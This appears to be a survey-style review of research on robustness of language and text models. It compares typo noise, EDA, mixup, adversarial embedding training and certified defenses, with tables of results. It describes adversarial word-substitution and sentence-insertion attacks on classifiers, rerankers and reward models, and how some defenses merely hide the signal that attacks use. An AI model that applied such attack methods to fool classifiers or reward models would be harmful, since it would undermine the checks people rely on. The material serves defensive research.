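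A more closely controlled test found a smaller but more consistent benefit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared the same fine-tuning recipe with and without a random typing error added to half the training items. On test items with a 10% mixture of errors, noise training raised accuracy in Portuguese from 93.0% to 94.6%. Accuracy on clean text was 96.4%, so the training recovered about half of the loss. The gain in English was 0.8 points, and clean accuracy did not fall in either language. These are averages over three training runs, and the confidence intervals for both gains exclude zero. The paper also warns against relying on a model's confidence, because a probability of 0.9999 doesn't guarantee that the decision would stay the same after one typo.

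Models that write code may benefit too. For one with a billion parameters, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) found the largest robustness gains from character noise and from a mixture of noise types.

For sentence encoders, the type of noise mattered more. Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors. For one copy, they replaced half of the matching pairs with pairs made of a sentence and its misspelt version. With 10% of characters wrong, that copy kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other, though it scored slightly lower on clean text. Training on character noise helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected against wrong characters just as well and kept the model's resistance to missing words.

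### Does artificial noise prepare a model for real misspellings?

Random letter edits are easy to generate, but users also make other mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk tested whether training a translation model on one kind of error protects it against other kinds. The table shows French-to-English results for a network that builds each word's vector from its characters. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

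| Training text | Clean | Letters fully scrambled | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real misspellings | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three mixed | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model learned to handle the noise in its training text and almost nothing else. A model trained on fully scrambled words could also handle words with two letters swapped, but not the reverse. Neither kind of artificial noise helped with real misspellings. Training on the mixture helped with every type of noise, but the mixture included real misspellings. Those scores are also somewhat inflated, because the training and test texts drew their errors from the same tables, so many of the test misspellings had already appeared in training.

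Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 real German errors. About a third spelled words as they sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out a letter. Their noise generators produced neither kind of error directly.

Karpukhin and colleagues got a much better result by mixing four kinds of letter edits, including deletions and insertions. The table gives their scores on the same sort of real misspellings, inserted at the highest possible rate.

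| Source language | Clean text, ordinary training | Misspelt text, ordinary training | Misspelt text, noise training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 | 12.5 | 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 39.6 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 27.5 | 16.6 | 18.9 | 21% |

On clean text, noise training changed scores by less than one point in either direction. The gains were much smaller at realistic error rates. When 2% to 3% of words were misspelt, scores rose by 1.2 points for French and 0.2 for German, and fell by 0.1 for Czech.

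Deletion contributed most. Leaving it out of the German mixture lowered the score by 8.4 points, compared with 4.5 for insertion, 3.1 for substitution and 0.3 for swaps. This fits the many missing letters in Belinkov and Bisk's sample, but it may not fully explain the different outcomes. Karpukhin and colleagues also used a newer type of network, milder noise and fresh errors on every pass, whereas Belinkov and Bisk prepared one fixed noisy copy of the training text.

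The protection did not extend to informal writing. On Reddit posts, noise training lowered the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6 and raised the French-to-English score from 23.6 to 24.1. Karpukhin and colleagues note that these posts contain few misspellings. The posts differ from edited text in their slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", and random letter changes don't resemble any of these.

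### Testing continuous methods on accidental noise

*Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2018) compared discrete and continuous noise in one Chinese-to-English system. The discrete version replaced a fifth of the words in each training sentence, favouring replacements with similar embeddings. The continuous version added Gaussian noise to every embedding. Both versions had the same additional training goals, which pushed the system to represent and translate a noisy sentence as it would the original. The table shows BLEU scores after five random changes to each test sentence.

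| Training | Unaltered | Five swaps | Five deletions | Five replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.4 | 33.0 | 28.7 | 21.0 |
| Word replacement | 43.6 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| Gaussian embedding noise | 44.4 | 35.8 | 30.9 | 24.6 |

Embedding noise gave the best score on unaltered text and beat ordinary training throughout, but it hardly reduced the drop in score on noisy text. Five replacements lowered the ordinary system's score by 20.4 points and the embedding-noise system's by 19.9, while swaps and deletions hurt the embedding-noise system slightly more than the ordinary one. Its higher scores on noisy text came almost entirely from its higher score on unaltered text. Training on replaced words reduced the drop from replacements to 13.2 points and the drops from swaps and deletions by about a point each.

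Random embedding noise is a weak perturbation, so training on shifts found by gradient search might protect better. In *AdvAug*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested translation systems on sentences in which 15% of the words had been replaced with similar ones. With ordinary training, the systems lost 8.9 BLEU points. Adversarial shifts to the embeddings of the source sentence reduced the loss only to 8.7, but shifting the embeddings of both the source and the target sentence reduced it to 7.0. This continuous method thus limited the loss about as well as a discrete one, adversarial word replacement, which lost 7.1 points but still had the higher score. The test may have favored the continuous method, because the replacement words had embeddings close to the originals and a language model had picked the most natural sentence out of 100 candidates.

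*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) introduced the word-replacement method. In its own comparison on standard test sets, a translation model trained with gradient-based shifts to its embeddings quickly adapted to them and often scored lower than a model trained on replaced words.

None of these translation tests included typos. There are few recent tests of embedding noise under typos, and even less evidence on mixup. *AdvAug* included plain mixup but reported its scores only on unaltered text.

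Cohen and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison. They fine-tuned a successor to BERT on 1,000 clean examples to name the relation between two words, then tested it on examples with damaged characters in those words.

| Training | Clean | Deleted character | Swapped characters | Doubled character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Random embedding noise (NEFTune) | 89.1% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
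| Adversarial embedding shifts | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| Adversarial shifts plus character edits | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Neither continuous method gained as much as one point, which is less than the variation between training runs. Adding character edits gained four to six points. To choose an edit, the program lists every version of a text with one character changed and estimates which one raises the loss most, using the same first-order gradient formula as for word swaps. The table shows that these edits helped where embedding shifts did not. Because the edits were selected, it does not show whether random typos would have helped as much. Two isolated words are also a hard case, because there is no surrounding sentence from which the model can infer the damaged word.

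In tests on sentences, continuous training can seem to protect against noise more than it does, because it also raises scores on clean text. In Cohen and colleagues' test with questions about tweets, FreeLB raised the score on text with deleted characters from 51.6 to 60.6. It also raised the clean score from 68.1 to 76.6, so the drop caused by the deletions shrank only from 16.5 points to 16.0. With the bank-message classifier, adversarial embedding shifts added 17 to 19 points when words were missing, swapped or replaced, but 24 points on clean messages. Those figures are for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When Cohen and colleagues trained all the weights, the gains were about one point or less.

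FreeLB did not always help even in this general way. On another question-answering task, it scored 44.0 on text with words replaced by others that sound alike, compared with 47.3 for ordinary training.

Some developers now use both kinds of noise. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) adds random character errors before the tokenizer runs and adversarial shifts after the embedding lookup, on the reasoning that each covers a stage the other misses. *Noise-Robustness Through Noise* (2025) combines character edits with random embedding noise. The reasoning is sound, but Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that the character errors provide most of the protection against typos.

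### How well do current language models cope without special training?

Large language models learn from web text that contains real typing errors, so in effect they have already had some discrete augmentation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. Their typo generator follows each language's keyboard layout, puts more errors into long words and leaves numbers unchanged. English-speaking judges found 10 of its 15 sample sentences natural, compared with about 5 for random letter edits.

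With typos in 10% of the words, average scores fell by 3.7% to 9.9% of their typo-free value, depending on the model. Larger models usually lost less. In Google's Gemma family, the loss shrank from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest, though Alibaba's Qwen family showed no such trend. Neither tuning models to follow instructions nor putting more solved examples into the prompt made them more robust.

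Typos did the least harm in English, where Qwen lost 5.6% and Gemma's score rose slightly. In Bengali, Qwen lost 17.5%. Typos at this rate hardly affected judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, but school mathematics problems were much more sensitive to them. With typos in 40% of the words, Gemma's average on those problems fell from about 48 to 33.

Realistic typos did less harm than random ones. On the mathematics problems, with errors in 70% of the words, one Gemma model scored 38.8 with keyboard-based typos and 12.0 with random letter edits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's original training data contained similar human errors. If so, tests with random characters, like those of Tao and colleagues, overstate the harm from ordinary typing, and further noise training may help less in practice than in those tests.

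The two studies' findings on model size are compatible, though they seem to disagree, because a model's probabilities can shift without changing its answer. Tao and colleagues found that among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, next-token probabilities shifted more in the 72-billion-parameter model (0.36) than in the 3-billion-parameter one (0.31).

Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier tests in which GPT-4, released in 2023, was the most robust of the models compared and handled misspellings nearly as well as human readers. Newer models probably do at least as well in English, so special training has less to improve. Small classifiers, sentence encoders and models for less common languages have more to gain from it.

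### Correcting the spelling or removing the tokenizer

A program can also correct the text before the model receives it. Belinkov and Bisk put sentences with real misspellings through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion for every error, and then translated the result with Google Translate.

| Source language | Clean | Misspelt | After spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
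| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spelling correction recovered 18% of the lost translation quality in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. Czech words have many grammatical endings, so the spell checker often offered a long list of candidates, and the first was often wrong. These results date from 2018, and a current language model would presumably correct spelling much better. Tao and colleagues expect correction to help most in front of sentence encoders used for search, which wrong characters harm most, and less in front of large language models. Unlike noise training, correction requires no change to the model, but it adds a step to every request.

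Another option is a model that reads characters directly, so a typo changes only one input unit. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, a character-level model from Google, the same way as three models that split words into pieces. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 49% to 55%. With words missing, all four kept 85% to 90%. These results are good evidence that splitting words into pieces causes part of the damage from typos, though CANINE still lost 30%.

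Belinkov and Bisk's older character-level systems lost far more. With one keyboard typo in every German word, a translation system that read single characters fell from 30.0 to 3.0 BLEU, and one that used word pieces fell from 34.2 to 0.6. The character-level system had no word pieces to break, but typos still disrupted the letter sequences it had learned. Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that ignores letter order by averaging the embeddings of a word's characters. In French, it scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled text, about eight points below their ordinary character-based model on clean text. Keyboard typos, which put a wrong letter into the average, still reduced its score to 4.3. Training on such typos raised that score to 29.8.

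## Which approach protects better against word changes chosen to fool a model?

Neither discrete nor continuous training is consistently better against an attacker who searches for word changes that fool the model, but combining them often works better than using either alone. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how they run the attack and how far training moves the embeddings.

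### A new random seed can look like a defence

Researchers can test every model on one saved set of altered texts, which Si and colleagues call static evaluation, or search for new alterations against each model, which is targeted evaluation. To compare the two, Si and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler and saved the altered texts. They then trained a second BERT classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed. The tests used 1,821 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 488 full reviews from IMDB, and the table gives accuracy.

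| Model | SST-2, saved texts | SST-2, new search | IMDB, saved texts | IMDB, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Retrained, second seed | 45.4% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| Retrained, third seed | 45.8% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 2.5% |

The retrained models have no defence, yet they appear to gain 40 points on SST-2 and 73 on IMDB when tested on the saved texts. Those texts are the ones that fooled the original BERT, so it scores badly on them by construction. A retrained model is just as vulnerable, but to different word changes, which a new search finds.

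Comparing a defended model with the original on saved attack texts therefore cannot separate the effect of the defence from the effect of retraining. Adding a model retrained without the defence would show how much retraining alone contributes. Even then, the test would only measure resistance to attacks built for another model, which is useful if attackers cannot query the real one. Fixed test sets are fair for random typos, because the typos were not chosen using any model.

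Models trained on stored adversarial examples also did well on the saved texts but badly against a new search for adversarial examples. Si and colleagues had to email some researchers to learn which kind of test their papers had used, so older results reported without the test method deserve caution.

### Adversarial examples, mixup and both

Si and colleagues' method, AMDA (Adversarial and Mixup Data Augmentation), first attacks a trained model and adds the altered texts that fool it to the training set. It then blends random pairs from the enlarged set inside BERT, as TMix does. A pair can contain two original texts, two altered ones, or one of each. The model trains on both the enlarged set and the blends.

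The next table gives accuracy under targeted attack.

| Training | RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | RoBERTa, IMDB, PWWS | BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | BERT, IMDB, PWWS | RoBERTa, AG News, TextFooler | RoBERTa, AG News, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.4% | 28.1% | 1.6% | 24.2% | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 12.5% | 24.8% | 3.1% | 25.8% | 44.6% | 67.0% |
| Mixup | 21.1% | 44.1% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 26.6% | 45.7% |
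| Both | 51.8% | 50.4% | 4.5% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 69.7% |

Using adversarial examples and mixup together protected better than using either alone in all ten combinations of model, dataset and attack that Si and colleagues tested. On AG News, adversarial examples provided most of the protection, and mixup alone provided almost none. On IMDB, mixup alone usually helped more than adversarial examples alone, but TextFooler still fooled the BERT model trained with mixup alone on all 488 reviews.

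The jump from 6.4% to 51.8% is also unusual. With BERT on the same reviews, the combination reached only 4.5%, or 17.4% when it blended one summary vector per text instead of every token's vector. On SST-2, it never exceeded 17.4% under TextFooler with either model.

Two features of the experiment limit the conclusions that the table supports. First, scores vary widely by chance between training runs. Four undefended RoBERTa models scored between 16.0% and 28.1% on IMDB under PWWS. The 3.3-point drop that adversarial examples appear to cause in that column is well within this range, while the largest gains are far outside it. Second, the models trained on adversarial examples learned from the same attack that was later used to test them, while the models trained with mixup alone did not. This favours the discrete method and the combination.

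PWWS was also allowed to replace an unusually large share of the words. It replaced an average of 37% of the words in a review when attacking the ordinary RoBERTa model, and 60% when attacking the combined one. Si and colleagues count the higher figure as further evidence of robustness, since the attack had to change more words. But a review with 60% of its words replaced may no longer express the same opinion, in which case the original label is a poor standard for judging the model's prediction.

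Generating new adversarial examples in every epoch did worse than generating them once. On SST-2 under the PWWS attack, it lowered the combined method's accuracy from 36.7% to 28.5%. Si and colleagues suggest that the early epochs produce examples too easy to be useful, because a barely trained model is easy to fool. Yoo and Qi's A2T may partly avoid this, because it trains on unaltered text for one epoch before its first attack.

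Mixing can also be done on the text itself. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) joined two texts, sometimes shuffling their sentences, and labelled the result in proportion to the number of tokens from each. The study trained BERT on ten examples per class and attacked the model with three programs. The best methods that change or mix labels improved robustness by 4% on average, while the best label-preserving edits lowered it by 1%. The gains came in topic classification, not sentiment classification, the reverse of what Si and colleagues found for mixup alone with RoBERTa. Each attack used only 100 texts, so both patterns are uncertain.

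### Gradient-based training under common attack limits

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest comparison of discrete and continuous defences under one set of rules. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news item (about 13 words in an item of average length) and 10% in a film review (about 21 words). It could try up to 50 substitutes per word and make at most 50 times as many queries as the length of the text. The altered text also had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate model. The defender could not see the attacker's list of synonyms.

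They trained BERT with each defence and attacked it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes TextBugger as choosing among five changes to an important word, including character edits and synonyms. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
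|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial examples | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial examples and mixup | 37.5% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| PGD on embeddings | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB without a radius limit | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Under TextFooler, training on stored adversarial examples protected better than ordinary FreeLB on short news items but worse on long reviews. This is probably because a long review allows far more combinations of substitutions, so the stored examples cover a smaller share of them. Stored examples also barely helped on reviews under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues point out that training on them requires knowing the attack in advance, while training with embedding shifts does not.

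Adding mixup to the adversarial examples brought no clear benefit here, although it helped in every test by Si and colleagues. Both teams tested BERT, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference. The limits on the attack may matter. Tuning may also matter, because Si and colleagues searched for the best blending weights and number of adversarial examples on each dataset.

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, was the best defence in five of the six tests. It drops the projection that keeps the shift inside a fixed radius, and it takes 30 gradient steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. In the sixth test, BERT-Attack on news items, ordinary FreeLB was slightly better than FreeLB++. RanMASK, which averages predictions over copies of the text with random words hidden, was better still at 49.5%.

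A separate test varied the radius and kept the rest of the method fixed. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled the accuracy of PGD training under TextFooler, from 21.8% to 43.6%. Raising it further to 1 gave 45.2%, and removing the limit changed nothing more. With a fixed step size η, the search can only travel so far:

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\delta_0\rVert + t\,\eta .$$

Once ε exceeds the right-hand side, the number of steps *t* determines the actual radius. Robustness rose with more steps up to about 30 for FreeLB++ and about 10 for PGD, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that shifts that are too large produce examples unlike any real text.

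These results fit the measurements in *PerturbScore*, where TextFooler edits often matched worst-case shifts of more than 0.2. Training within a radius of 0.01 does not expose the model to shifts that large.

### Why other studies found little protection

Si and colleagues left gradient-based training out of their comparison because, they wrote, earlier work had shown that it does not stop text attacks. They cite *TAVAT* (2020), which adjusts embedding shifts token by token. But that paper's conclusion lists better robustness among the things its method might still achieve.

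The rules of the attack explain part of the disagreement. With Li and colleagues' limits in place, even ordinary FreeLB gained 12.5 points on news items and 19.1 on reviews against TextFooler. FreeLB++, which searches more widely, gained another 19.9 and 15.9 points. In their standard form, most attacks don't limit the share of words they change, and a modest improvement can disappear when the attacker can keep replacing words until the model fails.

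Wang and Lin (2025) tested this stricter case in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, using the default settings of the TextAttack package. Ordinary BERT classified 6.6% of SST-2 sentences correctly under TextFooler. PGD training raised this to 8.7%, FreeLB to 8.6% and TAVAT to 10.7%. For RoBERTa on another set of film reviews, all three methods lowered accuracy slightly. BGE-M3, a newer and larger model, also gained little.

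These results don't necessarily contradict the benefit of a large radius, because the maximum shift of 1 that Wang and Lin set never took effect. They took only five steps of 0.03 from a starting shift of 0.05, so by the formula above, PGD and FreeLB could move the embeddings by at most 0.20. Wang and Lin also used a short search in training and an unrestricted attack in testing, while Li and colleagues used a long search and a restricted attack. Separating the two explanations would require testing a long search against an unrestricted attack, which neither study did.

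Training time is a practical reason to prefer short searches. Wang and Lin found that training on SST-2 took 2.6 times as long with FreeLB, and 6.3 times as long with PGD, as it did without a defence. A 30-step version of FreeLB needs about 30 forward and backward passes for every update.

### Guarantees against synonym swaps

All these accuracies depend on which word swaps the attack finds. A certified defence instead proves that no combination of permitted swaps can change the answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* does this with interval bounds. For each number in a word's embedding, it takes the smallest and largest value among the word's permitted synonyms. It then passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to obtain an upper limit on the loss. If that limit is low enough to guarantee a correct answer, the model is right on every variant of the text.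 A typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ variants. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this limit.

On IMDB, a small convolutional network trained this way scored 75.0% under a genetic attack, and the method proved that the network classified every variant correctly for 74.2% of the reviews. With ordinary training, the network scored 7.9% under the attack. Adding four copies of each review with random permitted synonyms raised that to 35.2%, but the bounds could certify only 0.3% of the reviews. Certified training lowered the network's clean accuracy by eight points.

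Random copies help less because the word combinations that fool a model are rare. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that about 91% of the neighbourhoods it examined withstood random substitutions more than 90% of the time. Almost every text had versions close to it that fooled the model, but they were a very small share of the possibilities. If one version in 10,000 fools a model, four random copies have a 0.04% chance of including one, whereas an attacker can search for it.

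Interval bounds need access to the inside of the network and become loose in deep ones. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoid both problems by voting. Their system makes many copies of the input, replaces every word at random from a list of up to 100 related words, and returns the most common prediction. Swapping a word for a synonym changes its list, but the old and new lists overlap. If $q_j$ is the smallest overlap for word *j*, then no allowed set of swaps can change any label's share of the vote by more than

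$$q_X = 1 - \prod_j q_j .$$

The prediction is safe if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$. Suppose the vote is 95% to 5%, a lead of 90 points, and an attacker can change 20 words. If the overlap for each word is 98%, $q_X$ is 33%, and the lead exceeds the required 66 points. If the overlap is 95%, $q_X$ is 64%, and there is no guarantee because the lead would have to exceed 128 points.

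Ye and colleagues certified BERT on 87.4% of IMDB reviews, compared with 91% clean accuracy for an ordinary BERT model. With a convolutional network, longer replacement lists narrowed the gap between clean and certified accuracy, but the longest lists lowered both. Lists of 20 words gave 88.5% clean and 65.6% certified accuracy, lists of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and lists of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

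The guarantee covers only the synonyms in the defender's table. When Li and colleagues let the attacker use a different table and averaged the copies' scores instead of counting votes, SAFER's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 39.5%. The methods that train on regions between synonyms have the same weakness. On AG News, when the defender and attacker used different synonyms instead of the same ones, ASCC fell from 39.0% to 28.2% and Zhou and colleagues' Dirichlet method fell from 44.9% to 28.7%.

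More recent certified defences are still tested largely on small, older networks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) also tests BERT, but *S-GBT* (2026) compares its method with others on convolutional and LSTM classifiers. *S-GBT* also measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so its figures are not comparable with the robust accuracies above.

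### When a defence only hides the signal

Attacks such as TextFooler are guided by the model's confidence, so a defence can raise accuracy under attack by making that confidence uninformative. Li and colleagues showed this with SAFER on AG News. Under TextFooler, the same model classified 31.8% of news items correctly when the system reported averaged scores and 78.6% when it reported vote shares. Votes from lightly altered copies of a text are often almost unanimous, so a damaging substitution may leave the reported result unchanged, and the attacker moves on to another word. Li and colleagues recommend averaged scores for comparing defences, though a deployed system could reasonably use votes.

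The same concern applies to the best method in Wang and Lin's benchmark. During training, it divides the model's scores by a temperature of 10 before converting them to probabilities, without altering text or embeddings. This raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 6.6% to 41.6%, and a version that adjusts the temperature for each text raised it to 43.3%. Wang and Lin credit better-calibrated confidence. But a model trained this way tends to learn larger scores, and if the division stops after training, its probabilities crowd towards 0 and 1. Part of the gain may then come from probabilities that change too little to guide the attack's search for word changes. An attacker who can see the raw scores could rescale them and try again.

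### Comparisons on newer models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares discrete and continuous training on three kinds of text-scoring model. The retriever, based on BERT, finds passages that match a search query. The reranker, based on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sorts those passages more carefully. The reward model, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, rates a language model's answers. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first, or if a rejected answer outscores the preferred one.

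One discrete method trained on simple edits, such as deleting a character or swapping two words. Another used HotFlip, which picks token replacements with the first-order gradient formula. Both penalise the model if the altered text $\tilde{x}$ gets a higher score *s* than the original *x*:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; s(\tilde{x}) - s(x)\big)^2 .$$

The continuous method was PGD on the embeddings. The table shows how many editing steps an attacker needed on average, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. The attack replaced words with suggestions from a masked language model, which none of the training methods had used.

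| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.9 | 87.6 | 48.6 |
| Simple text edits | 38.5 | 115 | 71.4 |
| Gradient-chosen token swaps | 35.2 | 111 | 76.2 |
| Embedding shifts | 36.2 | 90.9 | 65.8 |
| All three, plus inserted text | 44.0 | 116 | 83.1 |

Simple text edits protected better than embedding shifts, and combining the two protected best, on all three models. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against every version, partly because it could test 256 candidates at each step. Tamber and colleagues chose this large number because a smaller one would have made all the models look safer than they are.

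The comparison is not quite fair to the continuous approach. PGD took only one gradient step, and Tamber and colleagues chose its medium radius based on the loss on unaltered text rather than robustness. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the longer searches that worked best for Li and colleagues.

Neither approach reliably protects against an attacker who inserts whole sentences. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time with the ordinary reranker, 20.1% after training on embedding shifts and 23.0% after training on simple edits. Training on inserted text cut the rate to 0.2%.

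Discrete changes also protected better in a test on detectors of machine-written text. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), the A2T attack succeeded 45.5% of the time against an undefended detector. Virtual adversarial training on embeddings lowered this rate to 29.1%, but its token-aware variant, TAVAT, raised it to 54.6%. Randomly masking words lowered it to 11.2%. If the masking defence reported votes, some of its advantage could come from hiding the signal that guides the attack.

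*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without explicit safety training, larger classifiers were not consistently more robust. During adversarial training, larger classifiers needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, but more computation. At every size studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did from extra adversarial training, though the trend suggested that this might eventually reverse in much larger models.

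## What do the two approaches do to accuracy on unaltered text?

Both approaches can raise accuracy on unaltered text, mostly when labelled examples are scarce. Once a pretrained model has several thousand examples, either approach usually adds a percentage point or less, and altering the text or embeddings too strongly lowers accuracy.

### Small training sets gain most

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks with recurrent and convolutional networks that had no large-scale pretraining. The table gives average accuracy.

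| Training sentences | Ordinary training | With EDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9% | 79.9% | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 85.4% | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 86.9% | 87.8% | 0.9 |
| Full set | 87.8% | 88.6% | 0.8 |

With EDA and half of the data, average accuracy reached 88.6%, slightly above the best average without augmentation on the full data (88.3%). In these tests, EDA therefore greatly reduced the amount of labelled data needed to reach that accuracy, though it raised the best accuracy only a little.

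Blending follows a similar pattern. In the DoubleMix experiments, Chen and colleagues trained BERT on samples of SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. TMix raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points with 1,000 examples, 0.9 with 2,500, 0.5 with 5,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. On the full training sets of six tasks, EDA and mixup at a random layer each changed BERT's average accuracy of 90.0% by less than 0.1 points. DoubleMix, which blends a text with altered copies of itself, raised it by 0.7 points.

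FreeLB's 8.5-point gain on clean text in Cohen and colleagues' experiments also came from a very small training set, 200 questions about tweets.

*inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared discrete and continuous methods on the same BERT classifier. It used questions from Yahoo Answers, news items from AG News, and short questions from TREC, which are sorted by the kind of answer they ask for. The table averages results across the three datasets. Each full dataset had about 5,000 examples.

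| Training | 1 example per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.5% | 66.3% | 72.6% | 85.0% |
| EDA | 51.1% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 84.1% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 52.2% | 66.1% | 71.5% | 84.9% |
| Mixup of sentence vectors | 55.2% | 68.0% | 73.7% | 84.2% |

Mixup raised accuracy most with the fewest training examples and lowered it by almost a point on the full training sets. EDA lowered average accuracy at every training-set size, mainly because of TREC. With five examples per class, it cut accuracy on TREC from 59.2% to 51.8% but raised it on Yahoo by 1.9 points. TREC questions average ten words, so one deletion or swap can easily remove or displace the word that shows what kind of answer is needed. Results from the smallest training sets are unstable, and some scores had a spread of more than eight points either way across ten random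 seeds.

### What pretraining leaves to gain

Wei and Zou expected EDA to help pretrained models less. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested this on six datasets with the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They compared ordinary training with EDA and with back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into German and back. They tuned each option by trying 30 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. They then trained 20 models with the best settings and averaged the test scores of the ten that did best on validation data.

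The table shows the change in accuracy, in points. The first two rows are Wei and Zou's results for EDA alone. The other rows show the better result of EDA and back-translation.

| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| Convolutional, not pretrained | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
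| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

Even these small gains overstate the benefit of augmentation, because taking the better of two methods produces a slight gain by chance, and together the two had twice the baseline's tuning budget. BERT's average also depends heavily on MNLI. Without that dataset, all of BERT's gains would be well below one point.

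XLNet and RoBERTa had far more pretraining than BERT, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies the variety of wording that augmentation is meant to add. They looked at film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but an LSTM classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the dataset, compared with an average of 116 for a random hundred. RoBERTa's pretraining data probably included many such words.

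Later results mostly agree. *On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance* tested 12 methods on pretrained models and found that they helped minimally with a few thousand examples and hurt performance with more. For large language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that simple techniques such as EDA often lower performance on most tasks. One proposed reason is that random edits disrupt relations the model has already learned between distant words. Typo training had a milder effect in the Qwen experiments, where it changed clean accuracy by −4 to +1 points.

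An apparent exception from October 2026 is probably a mistake. Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, took 5,000 film reviews and made one altered copy of each. Adding copies in which a language model had changed some words raised BERT's accuracy from about 89% to 97.1%. They write that the test data contained no altered copies, but a tenth of the original reviews would be 500, and their BERT results cover 1,000 test reviews, a tenth of the doubled set. They seem to have split the data after adding the copies, which would have given many test reviews a near-duplicate in the training data.

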